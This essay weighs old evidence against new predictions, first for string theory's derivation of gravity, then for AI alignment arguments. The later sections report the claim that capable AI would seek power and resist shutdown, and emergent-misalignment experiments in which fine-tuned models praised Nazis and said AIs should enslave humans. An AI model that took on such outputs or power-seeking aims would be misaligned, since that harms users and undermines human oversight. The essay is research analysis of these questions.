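Scherk and Schwarz did use gravity in 1974, though, to decide what the mathematics describes. They also used its strength to reset the string tension. Strings the size of a hadron would make gravity far too strong, so Scherk and Schwarz made them about 10¹⁹ times smaller, which raised the tension by a factor of about 10³⁸. Had gravity been ten times stronger, string theorists would have chosen another tension. The existence of gravity and its strength therefore have different standing, as do the existence of fringes in the two-slit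 experiment and their exact spacing.

Rickles thinks we should view the result as an entirely new theory, because it applies to entirely different things. If so, gravity was the reason for proposing it. Gravity is also not endorsement-novel for the theory's main supporters, since it was part of their evidence for the theory. Witten told Horgan that learning in 1982 that strings require gravity was "the greatest intellectual thrill of my life". The people who had endorsed strings without thinking of gravity had mistakenly endorsed them as a theory of hadrons.

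This matters if the match could easily have been luck. A theorist who tries a failed theory on enough other problems may eventually find one it fits. There is no sign that Scherk and Schwarz searched like that, and a massless spin-2 particle could hardly have been anything but the graviton. Selection may still have played a part, because without the graviton, string theory would probably have disappeared like other abandoned theories of hadrons. To judge how lucky the match was, we would need to know how many of those theories someone could have revived in a similar way.

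### Rivals that have gravity already

The most general rival is quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model of particle physics. This framework does not require gravity, since the Standard Model describes all the other known forces without it. But *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) shows that if a field theorist adds a massless spin-2 particle, general relativity follows at low energies. So only the first half of the string derivation, which produces the particle, is specific to strings.

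At high energies, field theories of gravity usually give infinite answers because particles meet at points. Strings avoid this because they join smoothly. Witten concluded in 1996 that gravity is impossible in conventional quantum field theory, and Schwarz wrote in 2007 that the assumption of point particles "predicts that gravity does not exist!" He qualified this in two footnotes, writing that a field theory called N = 8 supergravity might turn out to be free of infinities, and that the contrast is no longer so sharp because some string theories are exactly equivalent to field theories.

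If field theory doesn't forbid gravity, the likelihood ratio depends on what share of field theory's probability we would have given to versions with a graviton had we not known about gravity. Gravity favours string theory by 10 to 1 if that share is a tenth but by only 2 to 1 if it is half, and nobody has a principled way to choose the share.

Other rivals, such as loop quantum gravity, start from general relativity's curved spacetime and try to make it obey quantum mechanics, so they entail gravity by assuming it. *Two cheers for string theory*, a blog post by a physicist who is not a string theorist, argues that string theory stands apart because gravity appears in it "whether you like it or not". However, string theory and a rival that assumes gravity both entail it, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and observing gravity favors neither.

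Any advantage must therefore come from the priors. Someone who had never heard of gravity would have little reason to assume a curved spacetime, while the core of string theory doesn't assume one. But this helps only if there was some other reason to believe in strings, and once physicists had a better theory of hadrons, no experiment gave them such a reason. The remaining reasons are mathematical. Witten points out that it is almost impossible to construct a consistent theory of strings. Physicists found only a few, and all of them contain gravity, so nobody picked the ones with gravity from a long list. This answers the charge of selection, but it doesn't make strings probable.

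Some physicists hope to show that string theory has no consistent rivals. In the blog post *This Week's Hype*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit discusses a calculation about gravitons in ten dimensions. Basic principles restrict the size of the first correction to Einstein's theory, and string theory can produce any value in the allowed range. Woit takes this as further evidence that string theory is consistent with anything. The mathematician John Baez compared it to a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0 and 100 per cent. Dalimil Mazac, who defended the calculation, replied that the lowest value the principles allow seems to match the lowest that string theory can produce, which nobody could have taken for granted. Another theory could still fall in the same range, and the calculation applies to a highly symmetric ten-dimensional world, unlike ours.

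### What else comes with strings

The premises that give gravity have other consequences too:

| Consequence of string theory | Has anyone observed it? | What supporters add |
|---|---|---|
| Forces similar to electromagnetism (in several versions) | Yes | Nothing |
| Six more dimensions of space | No | They are curled up and tiny |
| The dilaton, a spin-0 particle that accompanies the graviton | No | Something gives it a mass |
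| Supersymmetry, which pairs each known particle with a partner | No | The partners are too heavy for existing accelerators |
| Small corrections to Einstein's equations | No | They are too small to measure |

The simplest version, in 26 dimensions, also has an unstable vacuum and no matter particles. Supporters should therefore derive gravity from the ten-dimensional versions, where theorists removed the instability in 1976 and the graviton remained.

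The extra dimensions are a smaller problem for string theory than one might expect. In a theory of gravity, the shape of space can change, so some dimensions could curl up. A natural guess is that they would be about the size of the strings, some 10⁻³³ centimetres. We would not expect to see dimensions that small, so their absence from experiments is hardly evidence against the theory. String theorists do have to assume that exactly three dimensions are large, but field theorists also assume the number of dimensions rather than derive it.

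The failure to find supersymmetry counts more heavily against string theory. In 1996 Witten called supersymmetry the most important general prediction of string theory apart from gravity and the forces that resemble electromagnetism, and he looked forward to the next accelerators. By the early 2020s the Large Hadron Collider had found no partner particles. This doesn't refute string theory, which requires supersymmetry only at *some* energy, but supporters who would have counted a discovery in its favour can't treat the failure as irrelevant. Suppose a supporter had given the collider an even chance of finding the partners, while a rival theory ruled them out. The failure to find them should then halve the odds of string theory against that rival. If the supporter had expected only a 10 per cent chance, the odds should fall by a tenth.

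The hidden dimensions also affect which particles exist. Matter particles come in three families, and the Standard Model doesn't explain why. In a common type of string model, the number of families is half the absolute value of a whole number that describes the shape of the hidden dimensions. Theorists who wanted three families looked for a shape with the number 6 or −6, and Gang Tian and Shing-Tung Yau found one. There may be some 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to hide the dimensions, so choosing one that gives three families is accommodation rather than prediction.

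Rickles thinks string theory at least has a case for a *unique* accommodation here, since no other theory explains the number of particle families or the symmetries of the forces. He cites Schellekens's point that the success isn't trivial, because string theory still rules out infinitely many other sets of forces and particles. But Rickles doubts that uniqueness is a sign of truth, and notes that string theory looked closer to unique before theorists found several versions of it and many ways to hide the extra dimensions.

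He makes this claim about the particles, not about gravity. Gravity is less distinctive of string theory, since other approaches also have it. But string theory doesn't merely accommodate gravity, because nobody chose a shape or a setting to get it.

### A retrodiction without a new test

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg argued in 2007 that string theory had made progress in unification and explanation, but that without testable predictions we have little reason to believe it. Rickles answers that their standard would condemn nearly all research on quantum gravity, where experiments can't reach the relevant energies. He claims that string theory's virtues make it more credible and worth pursuing, not that they show it to be true.

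*Two cheers for string theory* argues that string theory does make predictions. Particles that collide at enormous energies should scatter like strings rather than points, but we can't build the accelerator needed to test this. Woit objected in the comments that nobody knows at what energy this would happen, and that the prediction assumes that strings interact weakly. If we trust that assumption, we also have to accept the vast number of possible worlds that follow from it, and the theory then predicts almost nothing about experiments we can do. If we don't trust it, we no longer know what a collision between strings would look like. It is fair to demand that supporters choose, because they have to derive all their consequences from one set of premises.

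The post also argues that we should compare string theory with quantum field theory in general, not with the Standard Model, because nobody complains that there are many possible field theories or that physicists must measure which one is right. Woit replied that field theories make countless definite predictions about experiments we can do, and that one of the simplest agrees with the results. Chapline (2016), in *Highlighting the usefulness of string theory*, complains that Witten overstates the evidence, since it is unclear whether string theory gives a natural explanation of the observed properties of particles.

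An old fact can still support a theory, so the critics' stronger point is that gravity is only one fact, that string theory's main rivals also entail it, and that string theory has little other evidence. Schwarz himself wrote in 2007 that gravity is "really the only direct experimental evidence" for string theory. A new test would help because it could distinguish string theory from those rivals, but an old fact that the rivals failed to explain would help just as much.

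Witten can therefore rightly claim that the core of string theory retrodicts the existence of a force like the one in general relativity. The strength of gravity, the inverse-square law and the three families of particles all needed further choices, so the core gets little or no credit for them. This makes the retrodiction much less specific than Einstein's for Mercury, which gave an exact figure.

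Suppose someone who had never heard of gravity thought string theory 50 times less probable than field theory. With a likelihood ratio of 10, learning that gravity exists would raise string theory's odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17 per cent if these were the only two options. That is a good reason to work on string theory, but it would not change string theory's odds against loop quantum gravity.

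## Expected utility theory in the debate over AI alignment

Expected utility theory describes how a consistent agent chooses when the results of its actions are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. An action's expected utility is the sum of these products, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. For example, a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 2.

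Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people intend. Some argue that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it were maximising expected utility, even if nobody designed it to. They conclude that such a system would probably seek power and resources and resist being switched off, because these behaviours would help with almost any goal. They have relied on mathematical theorems and familiar facts about people as evidence.

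### Ngo's request for predictions

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this argument in an online conversation. Ngo asked how much the theory's predictive successes in economics supported it, and whether it had successes elsewhere. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, yet people with those brains went to the Moon. He thinks selecting hard enough for results produces minds that work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and that this simple pattern carries over to new problems.

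Ngo said he wanted successful predictions, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky expected few, because people had usually already made the theory's predictions on shallower grounds. For instance, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex. Critics dismiss this as common sense, forgetting that organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it.

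Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence. But he thought people have often overestimated how strongly the data favour an elegant theory, and he considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up using some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that the theory hadn't successfully predicted anything about them.

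Yudkowsky offered one advance prediction, though nobody could check it in 2021. He predicted that if people train a large AI until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weight outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood. It will then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

Both men accepted that an old fact can support a theory, so they disagreed mainly about how much. Apollo is strong evidence against the view that evolution produces only habits tied to one environment. It is much weaker evidence against the view that people plan well but have goals they can't always compare, follow some rules regardless of the consequences, and sometimes contradict themselves. The likelihood ratio from Apollo between this view and expected utility theory is close to 1, because people like that could also reach the Moon.

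### Wentworth's bacteria

When the conversation appeared online, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prediction in the comments. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B at the cost of one unit of energy, and can turn B back into A for free. If it runs both reactions and wastes nothing, then B must be worth at least as much to it as A plus the energy, and A must be worth at least as much as B:

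b ≥ a + e and a ≥ b.

Together these imply that e ≤ 0, so energy would be worthless. The bacterium should therefore suppress one of the reactions.

Wentworth called this case obvious, and biochemists already called such loops "futile cycles". His bolder claim was that the same reasoning works for a whole network. At any moment, we should be able to give every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. Positive values of this kind exist exactly when no combination of the running reactions uses up some substances and produces none. The prediction could therefore be false, and Wentworth hadn't seen any data on it.

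But anyone who thinks that natural selection removes waste would expect the same result. Wentworth himself said that the prediction is trivial once we understand the theory, because it means that organisms don't squander resources. The prediction also involves no probabilities. For an example that does, he turned to organisms that store resources for an uncertain future.

Suppose stored fat is worth 10 in a hard winter and 1 in a mild one, while stored protein is worth 3 and 2. If an animal treats the fat as worth 2.8, it is acting as if a hard winter had a probability of 0.2:

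0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

It should then treat the protein as worth

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

The fat is used to set a free parameter, and the protein is used to test the theory, much as the two-slit experiment was used to find the wavelength of sodium light for later tests. This is a better test of expected utility theory than the futile cycle, though an evolutionary biologist could expect the same result without using the theory.

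As a fallback, Wentworth predicted that if a cell does run an apparently wasteful reaction, biologists should find that the reaction has a useful function nobody had noticed. Another commenter objected that this seems to protect the theory from refutation. Wentworth replied that if biologists looked and found no such function, it would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

Newtonians made two fallback predictions of this kind when they proposed unseen planets to explain the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. They found Neptune, but not the planet near Mercury. Both searches were fair tests because a planet heavy enough to explain the deviation would have to be in a particular place. A use for a chemical reaction is much easier to find, since the reaction might make heat or help the cell respond quickly. If biologists would find a plausible use 90 per cent of the time when the theory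 is true and 70 per cent when it is false, then finding one favours the theory by only 9 to 7, and failing to find one counts against it by 3 to 1. To make the test stricter, Wentworth would need to specify in advance what counts as a use and how large the benefit must be. He did some of this when he said he expected many exceptions in cells' signalling networks but few in metabolism.

### The comparison with thermodynamics

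Another commenter defended fallback predictions by comparing them with physics. Thermodynamics limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. If the engine runs between a hot source at temperature T₁ and a cold one at T₂, measured from absolute zero, the limit is

1 − T₂/T₁.

An engine working between 500 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 40 per cent of its heat into work. If such an engine seems to turn 1,000 joules of heat into 450 joules of work, physicists will look for an unseen energy source rather than give up thermodynamics.

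They also know that the source must supply at least 50 joules, and they can measure energy without assuming anything about this engine. Biologists looking for a hidden use have no comparable figure, because they infer how useful a substance is to a cell from what the cell does. Physicists trust thermodynamics partly because it has passed so many quantitative tests. Yudkowsky didn't claim his argument was that strong. He said that if it were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just call the alternative a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate.

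A commenter called dxu argued that a strong enough derivation makes advance predictions unnecessary. Noether's theorem links each conserved quantity in physics to a symmetry in the laws. Once we understand this, dxu wrote, we can't coherently imagine a universe with our laws in which energy isn't conserved. In dxu's view, critics should show that the derivation is flawed or that the laws don't have the properties it assumes. Asking why the theory hasn't made more predictions looked to dxu like a shortcut.

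Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since people have also proposed grand theories that link AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and much else. Yudkowsky added that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of idea and that we shouldn't hold them to the same standard. He thought that for an abstraction like probability or utility, we should ask how we know that the thing we are studying resembles it. Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction was precise enough to predict anything outside a few special cases. He wanted advance predictions mainly to tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

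dxu is right that a sound derivation from secure premises needs no further prediction. But Noether's theorem alone doesn't tell us that energy is conserved. We also need to know that the laws of physics stay the same over time, which physicists learned from experience. Mathematicians have likewise proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Someone still has to show that capable AI systems will meet those conditions.

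### Why the bare theory excludes nothing

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to the complete, actual history of what a system does and what happens to it, and 0 to every other history. The system then gets the highest available utility, whatever it did. For example, a rock that lies still for a century maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to lying still for a century and 0 to everything else.

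So we can build a version of the theory for any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Shah later agreed that the theory does exclude some behaviour if we specify everything a system would do, even in situations that never arise. For example, it excludes a system that would choose outcome A over B, B over C, and C over A. But he still held that coherence arguments don't imply any danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

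Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to require a simple utility function. "Win the game" is much shorter than a list of the moves a chess program would make in every position, and it helps us predict moves we haven't seen. The rock's utility function only repeats what the rock did. Requiring simplicity gives the theory content, but we then need evidence that AI systems will have simple utility functions.

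Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence arguments may imply a pressure against behaviour that they do not rule out. If training or competition gradually removes an agent's inconsistencies, some kinds of behaviour may be more likely to survive than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise suggests that competition may select for agents that we can model well as maximisers, though it warns that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. These claims concern how AI systems develop, so they are open to evidence in a way that the theory alone is not.

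### What the coherence theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
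- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change its preference.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Supporters usually defend the axioms with money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. They end up with B again, but with three dollars less. Supporters argue that a capable AI wouldn't let this happen.

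*There are no coherence theorems*, a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, objects that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how inconsistent beliefs can lead to a guaranteed loss, concern an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does involve strategies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

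Completeness is the weak point. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

An agent with a gap in its preferences could lose a dollar by swapping the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. Thornley points out that its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I turned down earlier". He shows that if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against its preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen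 formalized a similar rule in 2023.

One critic replied to Thornley that he needs a more convincing case against completeness and against other possible ways to establish Dutch book arguments. Another complained that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since Yudkowsky uses the phrase for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. That may settle what to call the theorems, but it doesn't supply the missing step. With the premises written out, the case for dangerous AI looks like this:

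| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Capable agents avoid choices that leave them worse off by their own standards | Training and competition tend to punish waste |
| Their preferences therefore satisfy the four axioms | No theorem, and completeness is in dispute |
| They therefore act as if maximising expected utility | The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem |
| Their utility depends in a fairly simple way on what happens in the world | An auxiliary assumption |
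| Power and survival help with most such goals | Plausible for ambitious, long-term goals, but less so for modest ones |

Apollo gives some support to the assumption about goals, because it shows that evolution produced creatures who can work for years towards a distant result. It gives much less support to the four axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. They prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If u is the utility of each amount in millions, and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

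0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5),

and the second requires the opposite.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to multiply values and probabilities only roughly, so choices like these don't refute him, but they show that a species can reach the Moon without satisfying the axioms exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that exact maximisation takes too much computation to be worthwhile for any realistic agent. A supporter could reply that smarter agents will get closer to exact maximisation, but would need evidence about agents that differ in intelligence.

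Ngo has since explained why he wants advance predictions when an argument like this has hidden assumptions. He starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves its prior probability for each extra bit of length. A hypothesis that uses ten extra bits to build in a known fact starts out 1,024 times less probable, so the ideal reasoner can treat old and new facts alike. But people can't measure the length of a theory in their heads, and auxiliary assumptions can hide a lot of complexity. Ngo therefore gives old facts some weight but new ones much more. This is a form of weak predictivism, and it fits this case well because people disagree about how much complexity the extra assumptions add.

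### Whether language models have coherent utilities

Language models are an obvious place to test Yudkowsky's prediction about trained systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' choices between possible states of the world become more decisive and less circular as the models grow. It fitted these choices with a Thurstonian model, in which each option has an average utility plus random variation. If two options' averages differ by one standard deviation of the combined variation, the language model should choose the option with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the language model, the better this kind of utility function matched its choices.

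This trend is what supporters should expect, but some of the evidence is less impressive than it looks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. A model that chose at random between each pair of three options would still avoid a cycle three times in four. Transitivity is also one of the easier axioms to satisfy. Many of the same models were biased by an option's position in the list. They did worst on the requirement that adding a third option shouldn't affect how they compare the other two.

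Models also do worse on moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of stories that varied in the seriousness of the situation and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model applied its ranking decisively in only 8, choosing the same way at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

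A utility function that fits one set of choices may also fail to fit the next. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with "value ladders", each made up of a statement and three weaker and three stronger versions of it. A ladder might vary how many people a policy helps. A model with coherent values should choose each step up the ladder more often when comparing it with the same 30 other statements. The results for 100 ladders cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values at all. They also suggested that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones may be more coherent than the originals. That would go against a simple link between capability and coherence, but the paper calls for more research.

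Researchers can also elicit coherent choices by instructing a model to make them. In its tests of continuity and independence, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instructs the model to act as an agent that maximises money. Passing these tests shows that a model can follow this instruction, but not that it would choose this way without it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study that found widespread violations of the four axioms, but far better compliance when models used more reasoning. This supports the idea that clever systems can be coherent with effort.

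Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. If one hotel is worth $200 to someone and another $150, then $50 should make up for getting the second instead of the first. The models' answers had large and persistent inconsistencies. A model could judge a person's preferences inconsistently and still have consistent preferences of its own, so the result bears only indirectly on Yudkowsky's prediction.

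*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks instead at how models fail. It divides their errors into bias, which is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would make mostly biased errors. If a system's squared bias were 0.04 and its variance 0.16, four-fifths of its error would come from inconsistency. In an artificial task, variance came to dominate as models got larger. This counts against the idea that greater capability brings a single consistent goal, at least in that task. However, a system can be inconsistent about how to reach a goal that never changes.

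Even a clear trend towards coherence would have more than one explanation. Language models learn from human writing, and most people's stated preferences are roughly transitive, so a better imitator would also look more coherent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function. Yudkowsky's prediction was also about how an AI divides limited resources between plans, which few of these tests measure. A more direct test would give a system a budget and a set of risky projects, with no instruction to maximise anything. Researchers would infer the system's utilities from some of its decisions and use those utilities to predict the rest. They would then compare weaker and stronger systems, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than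 those from a model of how people divide the same budget.

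## Persona and simulator accounts of language models

Expected utility theory describes an ideal agent, and its supporters have to argue that AI systems will come to resemble one. Simulator theory and the persona selection model start instead from how developers build language models. Supporters of these two accounts say the accounts predict some of the strangest results in recent alignment research, including one that surprised the researchers who found it.

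### Models as simulators of characters

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of books, web pages and computer code. In post-training, developers adjust it to give helpful and harmless replies in conversation. A base model has had only pre-training.

Simulator theory comes from a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus, who argued that a base model is best understood as a simulator of characters, not as an agent with goals of its own. A model can more easily predict what someone in a story or an online argument will write next if it has some representation of what that person knows and wants. The model doesn't favor its characters, just as the laws of physics don't favor us, and it will continue a story to the hero's death if the opening suggests that ending. It can also simulate people who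 don't know facts that it states correctly elsewhere, so a character's mistake doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

The essay was about base models such as GPT-3. Applying it to an assistant such as ChatGPT takes a further claim about post-training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, spell out. They published it in February on a blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has two parts:

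1. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

They say that the idea isn't new and credit janus, among others. What they add is a rule for working out the effects of further training. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would give that reply, and we expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule applied to a list of possible characters. In this invented example, the Assistant writes three pieces of code, all with security flaws that nobody asked for:

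| Character | Probability before training | Chance of a flaw in each piece of code | Probability after three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Careless coder | 0.019 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| Malicious coder | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

If the user had asked for the flaws, all three characters would have supplied them. The flawed code then wouldn't change the probabilities, just as the dark kitchen didn't in the earlier example.

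The strict version can't be quite right. It implies that thousands of such examples would make the malicious coder persona almost certain, but real models don't change that completely. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Training on insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what happened when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Here the examples were 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with a reply that did what the user wanted but also contained a security flaw, which the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about.

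They then asked the model about other subjects. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it named leading Nazis and praised their propaganda. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The model gave such answers about 5 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the question.

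As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned on secure code, which didn't cause broad misalignment. In another control, the training replies still contained insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment almost disappeared. So learning to write flawed code isn't enough to cause it.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code in four models. They had GPT-4o score each version's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

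| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did no harm in the two GPT models. In Qwen3, it lowered the score by 11 points and made the answers much less coherent, so some of the drop after insecure code probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

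Training on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, while correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. They also produced it in a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers, without showing the model any examples. Training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers from a model that had learned from insecure code.

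### What researchers expected beforehand

Betley and colleagues weren't testing simulator theory, although they had read about it. Their result surprised them and most of the other alignment researchers they asked before publishing it. In the two and a half years since janus's essay, no supporter of the theory had published the experiment or described its outcome.

One supporter came fairly close to predicting the finding. More than a year earlier, they warned that a base model has already learned many forms of human deceit and manipulation, and that training could reward a model for using them. They now say that emergent misalignment was obvious in advance. But their warning was mainly about flattery and deceit that win approval from the people rating a model's answers. They didn't predict that training a model on flawed code would lead it to praise Nazis, or that this wouldn't happen if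 the training prompts asked for the flaws.

For the 2022 theory, emergent misalignment is a retrodiction. The 2026 statement is in a weaker position, because Marks and colleagues knew about the finding and present it as the first evidence for their model. They say the model "accounts for" several surprising results, which is more accurate than "predicts". Supporters can't combine the 2022 essay's independence from the finding with the 2026 statement's detail and credit both to a single theory. Writers had been extending janus's idea to assistants since 2023, and supporters would have a better case if they could show that somebody had stated the rule about training examples before February 2025.

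### What the core entails

With the premises written out, the derivation of emergent misalignment looks like this:

1. The model has learned to simulate many characters (core of both theories).
2. Post-training makes one of them the default (core of the 2026 theory).
3. Further training changes that character to fit the new examples (core of the 2026 theory).
4. The character that best fits the insecure code is malicious in general (auxiliary assumption).

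The argument depends heavily on the last premise. Many people might slip security flaws into code without being generally malicious. A spy would do it but otherwise behave normally, an employee might do it so that the company always needs him to fix things, and a teacher's assistant might do it to prepare exercises. None of them would praise Nazis in an unrelated conversation. If GPT-4o had stayed polite on every other subject, supporters could have said that training had selected one of these characters. The core therefore permits emergent misalignment but doesn't entail it, and it doesn't determine how often the misaligned answers should appear.

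The core of the persona selection model comes much closer to entailing the result of the control with requested code than to entailing the misalignment. Supplying flawed code to someone who asks for it is not a sign of malice, so on this model it shouldn't make the Assistant malicious. Supporters would have needed a contrived assumption to explain the opposite result.

But other explanations of the control don't involve characters. If a user asks for flawed code, the original model may already be inclined to write it, so training has less to change. Or the model may learn to write flawed code only when someone asks. The control is strong evidence against the view that any training on flawed code causes the damage, but much weaker evidence against these explanations.

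### Explanations by internal features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's internal activity to see which made it misaligned.

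The most effective feature was labeled "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

This is only partly a rival to the persona selection model, because Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies characters learned in pre-training. A stricter rival would drop the characters. On that account, fine-tuning strengthens whichever features make the training answers more probable, and these features also affect other answers. Some evidence fits this account better. The ten most effective features include one for understatement and one for first-person narrative. Different kinds of bad advice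 strengthened different mixtures of features, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Supporters of persona selection can reply that the language model simulates a range of characters, but this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of features.

The link to pre-training was also partly built into the method. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training text, so any feature it found was likely to be active on some of that text. A feature that makes a model talk like a villain will probably be active where villains talk. The more severe part of the test was whether the features that control misalignment would involve characters at all, since they could have been about software security instead. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own view. Researchers may find too much evidence for it, because features that a model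 keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Before any misaligned version of the model exists, it identifies a set of directions in the model's activity that represent characters, so nobody could have picked them because they changed during fine-tuning. It also compares them with random directions.

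*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward result for persona accounts. The study found that, in four openly available models, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. But text with relevant content wasn't enough by itself to cause emergent misalignment, and the structure of the replies, or phrasing typical of a language model, also played an important part.

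If all that matters is what sort of character would write the text, nasty text written by people should have the same effect. A supporter could reply that such text is weak evidence about the Assistant unless it looks like something the Assistant would write. That reply is reasonable but adds an auxiliary assumption, and supporters would have to specify in advance which kinds of text count.

### Damage to the model's ability to play characters

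Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data damages the machinery that a model uses to represent characters and keep them apart, which they call *persona-model collapse*. This collapse could happen along with a shift towards a darker character, so their proposal is compatible with the persona selection model, but it gives a different account of what goes wrong.

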